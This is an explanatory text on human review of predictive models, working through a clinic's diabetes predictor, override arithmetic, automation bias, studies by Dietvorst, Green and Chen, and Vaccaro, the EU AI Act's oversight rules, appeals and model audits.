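Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut*, an interactive display, and studied how professional data scientists used it to examine models. The participants had different reasons for interpreting a model, adapted their explanations to their audience, and asked to use the tool in their own work. This is evidence that data scientists want interactive displays, but it doesn't show that people find more faults in a model with an interactive display than with a printed chart.

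Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists who could run their own checks on the data but still missed most of the planted problems. One said it was hard to evaluate what the tool showed without first having a hypothesis. Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that let people ask follow-up questions, but they didn't test one.

The effect of interaction depends on what it reveals. In the experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, people understood the model better when they could hover over a curve to see explicit values. But they also had more information than people who couldn't hover, so the interaction itself may not have helped. In another of these experiments, the extra detail shown on hover made people less likely to notice bias. In the blackjack study, people made better moves when they could see the model's concepts, but being able to change them did not significantly improve their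 moves further.

Showing predictions within a person's surroundings can increase over-reliance on them. Liu and colleagues asked 32 people wearing an augmented-reality headset to choose the best of four targets in a two-floor building under time pressure, with suggestions from an AI that was 75% accurate. People saw the suggestions either on a flat map or in an "X-ray" view, which showed the targets through the walls in their real positions. The X-ray view helped them relate the information to the building, but also led them to accept more wrong suggestions. Possible reasons from the interviews include the view's realism and the impression that targets were closer than they were.

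The clinic could test its display for this effect by including old cases that it knows the model got wrong. If doctors accept more of the wrong predictions with the interactive version than with a plain table of risks, the display is making them less careful, even if they like it.

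## When human review corrects a black-box predictor

A doctor who doesn't know how a model reached its prediction can still overrule it. Overruling makes decisions more accurate only if the doctor overrules wrong predictions much more often than right ones, and the doctor has to be more selective the more accurate the model is.

### The condition for overrides to help

Suppose a model makes yes/no predictions and is right for a share *a* of patients. A reviewer overrides a share *w* of its wrong predictions and a share *r* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong prediction always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. The accuracy after review is therefore

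$$a-ar+(1-a)w$$

The review helps if it corrects more predictions than it spoils:

$$(1-a)\,w>a\,r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{w}{r}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the model is right 85% of the time, the reviewer must override wrong predictions more than 5.7 times as often as right ones for review to improve accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 19.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 predictions when a reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

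| Model accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors corrected | Right predictions spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 120 | 70 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 60 | 85 | 82.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 95 | 87.5% |

This reviewer has some skill, being four times as likely to override an error as a correct prediction. At that level of skill, overrides raise accuracy by five points with the weakest model but lower it by 7.5 points with the best one, which leaves few errors to fix and many correct predictions to spoil.

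In other words, more than half of the overrides must be right. At 85% accuracy, this reviewer makes 145 overrides, of which 60 (41%) are right. A clinic can check this share more easily than the ratio, because it needs outcomes only for patients whose predictions a doctor changed.

The condition assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a patient who becomes ill is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic flags everyone with a predicted risk above 10%. This threshold left 150 of the 250 held-out patients unflagged, including 4 who developed diabetes. Suppose a doctor adds 20 of the 150 to the follow-up programme, including 3 of those 4. Only 15% of these overrides are right, and accuracy falls from 69% to 63%, but the total harm, counting 1 for each false alarm and 9 for each missed case, falls from 110 to 100. Removing flagged patients from the programme reduces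 the harm only if more than nine in ten of them would have stayed healthy.

### Overriding only the uncertain predictions

A model with 85% accuracy is more reliable for some patients than for others. Suppose it is 95% accurate for the 600 of the 1,000 patients whose predicted risks are close to zero or one, and 70% accurate for the other 400. In each group, the reviewer again overrides 40% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions.

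| Group | Errors corrected | Right predictions spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 confident predictions | 12 | 57 | −45 |
| 400 uncertain predictions | 48 | 28 | +20 |

Reviewing every prediction lowers the accuracy to 82.5%, as before, but reviewing only the uncertain ones raises it to 87%. The clinic can do this without knowing how the model works, but it needs calibrated probabilities. If they are overconfident, the model's worst mistakes will be among the predictions that nobody checks.

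The same arithmetic applies to a single patient. If a calibrated model gives a 95% probability of "no", the odds are 19 to 1 that "no" is right. To justify an override, the doctor needs evidence more than 19 times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right, and a vague feeling that something is off is rarely that strong.

### What a reviewer can add

Guo and colleagues describe an ideal user who draws every possible conclusion from the patient's record. A reviewer who sees only that record can't do better than this user. If the model already performs almost as well as the ideal user, the reviewer has almost no chance of meeting the condition without another source of information.

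One source of corrections is a fact the model lacks. Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% risk of diabetes, and the patient mentions that a sister has just been diagnosed with it, which the record doesn't include. If such news is twice as common among people who go on to develop diabetes as among those who don't, the odds double from 0.25 to 0.5 and the risk rises to 33%, but the prediction is still "no". The doctor must also make sure the model doesn't already use the fact. A doctor who raises the risk because the patient looks overweight is counting body mass index twice, since the model already includes it.

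A reviewer can also know about a fault in the model. If a laboratory reports blood sugar in the wrong units, a doctor who knows this can reject every prediction based on that laboratory's results. Nearly all of these overrides will be justified, because the doctor knows the inputs are wrong and isn't just reacting to a surprising output. A clinic that controls the model would do better to fix the fault for everyone, but if a supplier controls it, overriding may be the only remedy until the supplier acts.

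Finally, a reviewer may have time to investigate. A doctor who repeats the blood test gets information that wasn't available when the model made its prediction. Two minutes is enough to reread a record but not to arrange a test or telephone a patient, and 1,000 reviews of that length take about 33 hours. If the clinic skips the 600 confident predictions, the same 33 hours allow five minutes for each of the others. Many organisations don't make this choice. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, observes that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

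### Automation bias

Under time pressure, the easiest course is to accept whatever the model predicts. Relying too readily on automated output is called automation bias, and it lowers both *w* and *r*. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves accuracy at the model's 85%, which is better than the 82.5% achieved by the reviewer who tries to help. But automation bias loses the improvement that a reviewer able to spot errors could make, and it leaves patients relying on a check that isn't happening.

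Reviewers also find it harder to stay alert when a model is accurate. If it is right 95% of the time, they see an average of 19 correct predictions for every wrong one, so careful checking usually finds no error.

In the loan experiment by Chae and colleagues, people who believed the model was 96% accurate were only 1.1 times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. For those who believed it was 63% accurate, the ratio was 2.5. Either ratio was enough to improve accuracy in the experiment, because half of the predictions were wrong. At the model's usual accuracy of 85%, the same behaviour would reduce accuracy to about 73% in one group and 80% in the other. People might behave differently if errors were rarer, but the ratio would have to be more than twice the higher of these two for their overrides to improve accuracy.

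### People who adjust forecasts

When the prediction is a number, a reviewer can change it a little instead of rejecting it. Let *e* be the true value minus the forecast, and *d* the adjustment. The error after the adjustment is *e* − *d*, and the average squared error falls if

$$E[de]>\tfrac{1}{2}\,E[d^2]$$

A person can sense correctly when a model's forecasts are too high or too low and still make them worse by adjusting too much. Suppose someone moves every forecast up or down by 10 points. This lowers the average squared error only if the forecasts needed to move more than 5 points in the chosen direction, on average. If they needed to move 4 points, the adjustments raise the average squared error by 20, whereas adjustments of 5 points would lower it by 15.

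In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) studied what happens when people are allowed to make such adjustments. They started from the premise that people often refuse to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger.

In the first study, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts. Before starting, most had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second group made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model.

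Even a little control made people more likely to choose the model. In another study, with 816 participants, 68% chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles and 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust them at all. Letting people change half of the forecasts by any amount was less reliable. When 1,040 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, this option led more of them to choose the model but didn't improve their accuracy, partly because some made large changes.

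In a fourth study, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. Over ten forecasts, those who adjusted freely had significantly larger errors than those who used the model unchanged. Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
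|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecast, without seeing the model | 24.5 |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and people who chose different methods may have differed in other ways. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall.

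So adjusting the predictions improved accuracy compared with ignoring the model, but reduced it compared with using the model unchanged. If the clinic's doctors would otherwise ignore the predictions, it may be worth accepting some unhelpful changes.

These participants had little to contribute because they had no information that the model lacked, but professionals sometimes have such information. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced the error but their small ones didn't. This is consistent with people making large changes when they know something specific and small ones when they merely feel like changing the number. A limit of 10 percentiles would block the large, useful adjustments. For such experts, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest limiting how many forecasts they can change instead of how far they can change each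 one.

### Judging defendants and borrowers with risk scores

Courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. In Green and Chen's experiment in *Disparate Interactions*, people recruited online predicted how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date. Some saw a risk score for each defendant, and everyone was paid for accuracy. People who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but were less accurate than the score alone. Participants also couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's.

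The score led participants to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones. An audit of the score alone couldn't detect this difference, because it arose from how people responded to the score.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, extended the work to loans and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some improved performance, but whichever one was used, people did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate. They need to be able to adjust their reliance in this way for their overrides to be useful.

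Better predictions also don't guarantee better decisions, because judges and lenders have goals besides avoiding risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) had 2,140 laypeople make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Seeing a score changed how much weight participants gave to risk, though nobody had decided that it should. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid.

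The participants in all three studies were laypeople, whereas a judge has experience, can question the defendant and has to justify the decision. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a risk score affects an untrained person's reasoning than of how often judges would be right.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

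People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Results included | Combination compared with the better of human or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than humans alone | −0.54 |
| Humans better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| Decisions between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

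Two tasks in one of the experiments show the contrast, even though participants used the same interface for both and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When the AI is 73% accurate, people have to override its errors more than 2.7 times as often as its right predictions for their review to improve accuracy. On the bird images, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also overrode some right predictions. On the hotel reviews, if they corrected 40% of the errors, they must have overridden about 20% of the right predictions, a ratio of only 2. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to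 trust it. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the benefit depended on this ability.

The experiments didn't assign people at random to be better or worse than the AI, and tasks where people did better may also have differed in other ways. The results varied widely, and much of the variation is unexplained. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured scores also introduces a small bias, because the better score is more likely to have been raised by chance. With 50 people in each group and no real difference between people and AI, this bias would be about 0.08 standard deviations at most, so it can't explain the whole loss.

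Neither showing an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference in this analysis. In the clinic's example, the confidence score was useful for deciding which patients to review at all, which is different from showing people the score and leaving the decision to them.

A follow-up on generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, results were better when the AI gave an explanation, but only in the comparison with people working alone.

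The follow-up excluded simple predictive models like the clinic's, so its results don't directly update the earlier figures for those models. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But few of its studies were in the first analysis, which makes the agreement between the two analyses more convincing.

Both analyses suggest dividing the work as an alternative to having a person review everything. In the first, only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone could have been due to chance. In the second, combinations that divided the work did significantly better than those that didn't, though this was an exploratory comparison of different experiments. At the clinic, the model could handle the 600 patients for whom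 it is reliable while doctors collected new information about the other 400.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

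- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop the system safely

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The later date would probably apply to a diabetes predictor sold as a medical device.

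Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 gives reviewers the power to override a system but doesn't include a test of whether their overrides are right. A supplier could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the clinic's doctors could still lower the accuracy from 85% to 82.5%. A regulator might argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system if their review makes it worse. The article would support that reading, but it doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness.

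Awareness of automation bias may not help either. Suppose a doctor overrides 20% of wrong predictions and 5% of right ones, which reduces accuracy to 83.75%. After a warning about trusting the model too much, the doctor doubles both rates, to 40% and 10%. The doctor is still four times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one, and accuracy falls to 82.5%. To help, the warning would have to make the doctor better at telling wrong predictions from right ones.

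Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The Act mainly requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to enable awareness of automation bias. But people's reliance on a system also depends on its design and the context in which they use it. A provider can write a good warning but can't control how much time a clinic gives its doctors for each patient. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce.

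For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act also forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Suppose two people each reject 40% of wrong matches and 10% of right ones, and their judgements are independent. Requiring both to confirm then blocks 64% of wrong matches and 19% of right ones. The rule makes sense if acting on a wrong match is much worse than missing a right one.

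The clinic could instead change a prediction only if both doctors would independently override it. They would then override 16% of errors and 1% of correct predictions, a ratio of 16, which is well above the 5.7 needed to improve accuracy. Accuracy would rise from 85% to 86.6%. In practice, two doctors who read the same record will often make the same mistake. The rule still helps if the second doctor is at least 1.5 times as likely to confirm a good override as a bad one.

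### Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He cites evidence suggesting that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of human oversight gives a false sense of security.

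Some laws restrict decisions made entirely by machine or give people a right to human intervention. An agency can satisfy such a law by adding a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Requiring the reviewer to play a meaningful part doesn't help if they can't recognise the machine's errors. The reviewer may also take the blame for a mistake, even though the agency chose the algorithm, the supplier built it, and neither gave the reviewer a realistic way to catch the mistake.

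Green proposes moving the main responsibility for oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under such a rule, the clinic would have to go beyond promising that a doctor would check each prediction and show from a trial that the doctors' overrides were right more often than not, or explain what else the review was for.

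Green also cites evidence against his own position. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for reports of child neglect and abuse, and the staff who screen the reports overrode many of those scores. They had information besides the score because they had spoken to the people making the reports. This shows that people can catch errors in real work, under conditions that the laboratory experiments mostly lacked. Staff in other offices may not do as well, so Green wants each agency to produce its own evidence.

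### Responsibility, appeals and stopping the model

Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve people. A patient may not want treatment that the model's prediction would support, and a judge may think that a small risk doesn't justify keeping someone in jail. These decisions depend on values, and someone has to be answerable for them. A clinic could reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to keep people involved, but it should know how many more errors to expect. A fall from 85% to 82.5% means 25 more wrong decisions for every 1,000 patients.

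This argument works only if the reviewer has real authority and enough information to use it. A reviewer who has no means of questioning the predictions they approve isn't really making the decisions, even though they can be blamed for them.

Appeals are also easier to defend on grounds of accuracy, because the people who appeal aren't a random selection. Suppose a model decides 1,000 applications for a benefit and is right about 850. Of the 150 people with wrong decisions, 60 appeal, as do 34 of the other 850. The model is wrong in 64% of the appealed cases. A reviewer who overrides 40% of the errors and 10% of the right decisions will correct 24 and spoil about 3, which raises overall accuracy to about 87%. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 decisions, overall accuracy would fall.

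Applicants also bring facts, such as a payslip showing that the recorded income is wrong. However, an appeals process corrects only some errors, because people don't appeal when they receive a benefit by mistake, and those who most need help may be the least able to appeal.

Stopping a model requires a different kind of judgement, because the person in charge only has to know that too many predictions are wrong, not which ones. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. At 85%, it should make about 15 errors in 100 cases, and the clinic decides to investigate if it makes more than 22. The model would exceed that limit only about 2% of the time at its original accuracy, but about 70% of the time after the fall. A doctor who sees a few patients a week would have little chance of noticing the change.

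The clinic has to wait up to five years for its patients' outcomes, which is too long to wait before an emergency stop. In the meantime, it can monitor the inputs. If the laboratory changes its units, the median blood sugar will jump to 18 times its usual level that day, and a line chart will show the jump.

### Reviewing one case or auditing the whole model

Many faults can't be seen in a single case. In the earlier example, 30% of patients under 40 with a diabetic parent developed diabetes. Suppose the model gives them all a risk of 12%. A doctor who sees one such patient can't tell that the prediction is too low, and the outcome won't reveal it either, because most of these patients stay healthy. An analyst looking at all 50 would find 15 cases where the model predicts 6. If the model were right about this group, a result that high would occur less than once in 1,000 samples. But if the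 analyst found the group by searching, they would still need to confirm the result on new patients.

When a doctor overrides a prediction, only that patient benefits, and the next doctor has to notice the same problem again. An analyst who finds the fault can have it corrected for all future patients, or can warn doctors about this group if the supplier won't change the model.

Visual analytics is better suited to auditing the model than to reviewing single cases. Its calibration curves, subgroup searches and charts of errors over time combine data from many patients to show patterns that no individual record contains. A display for one patient mostly rearranges information that the doctor already has. An audit also works on a black box. The analyst can take days over it, ask colleagues and test a suspicion on other data, whereas a doctor usually has to decide before the patient leaves.

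But an audit can't reveal that today's patient has a newly diagnosed sister. It also depends on recorded outcomes, which may be late or wrong, and on someone with the authority to act on the findings. Reviewers still have to supply facts about individuals, but they can use an audit to choose which cases to check. The display might mark patients who resemble few people in the training data, or who belong to a group for which the model has a known fault.

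The audit can also cover the reviewers' decisions. Suppose the clinic records the doctor's reason for each override and later compares the override with the outcome. When the predictor is 85% accurate, 60 of the 145 overrides are right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 49%, so the clinic can be fairly sure that the overrides do more harm than good. A chart that groups them by reason might show that 30 concerned a new medication and that 24 of these were right, compared with 36 of the other 115. If doctors had made only those 30 overrides, accuracy would have risen to 86.8%.

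If the pattern holds for later patients, the clinic can tell its doctors to override predictions for that reason and to be more careful about overriding them for other reasons. It can also add the medication to the model as a feature, so patients benefit from what the doctors noticed even when nobody has time to review their cases.
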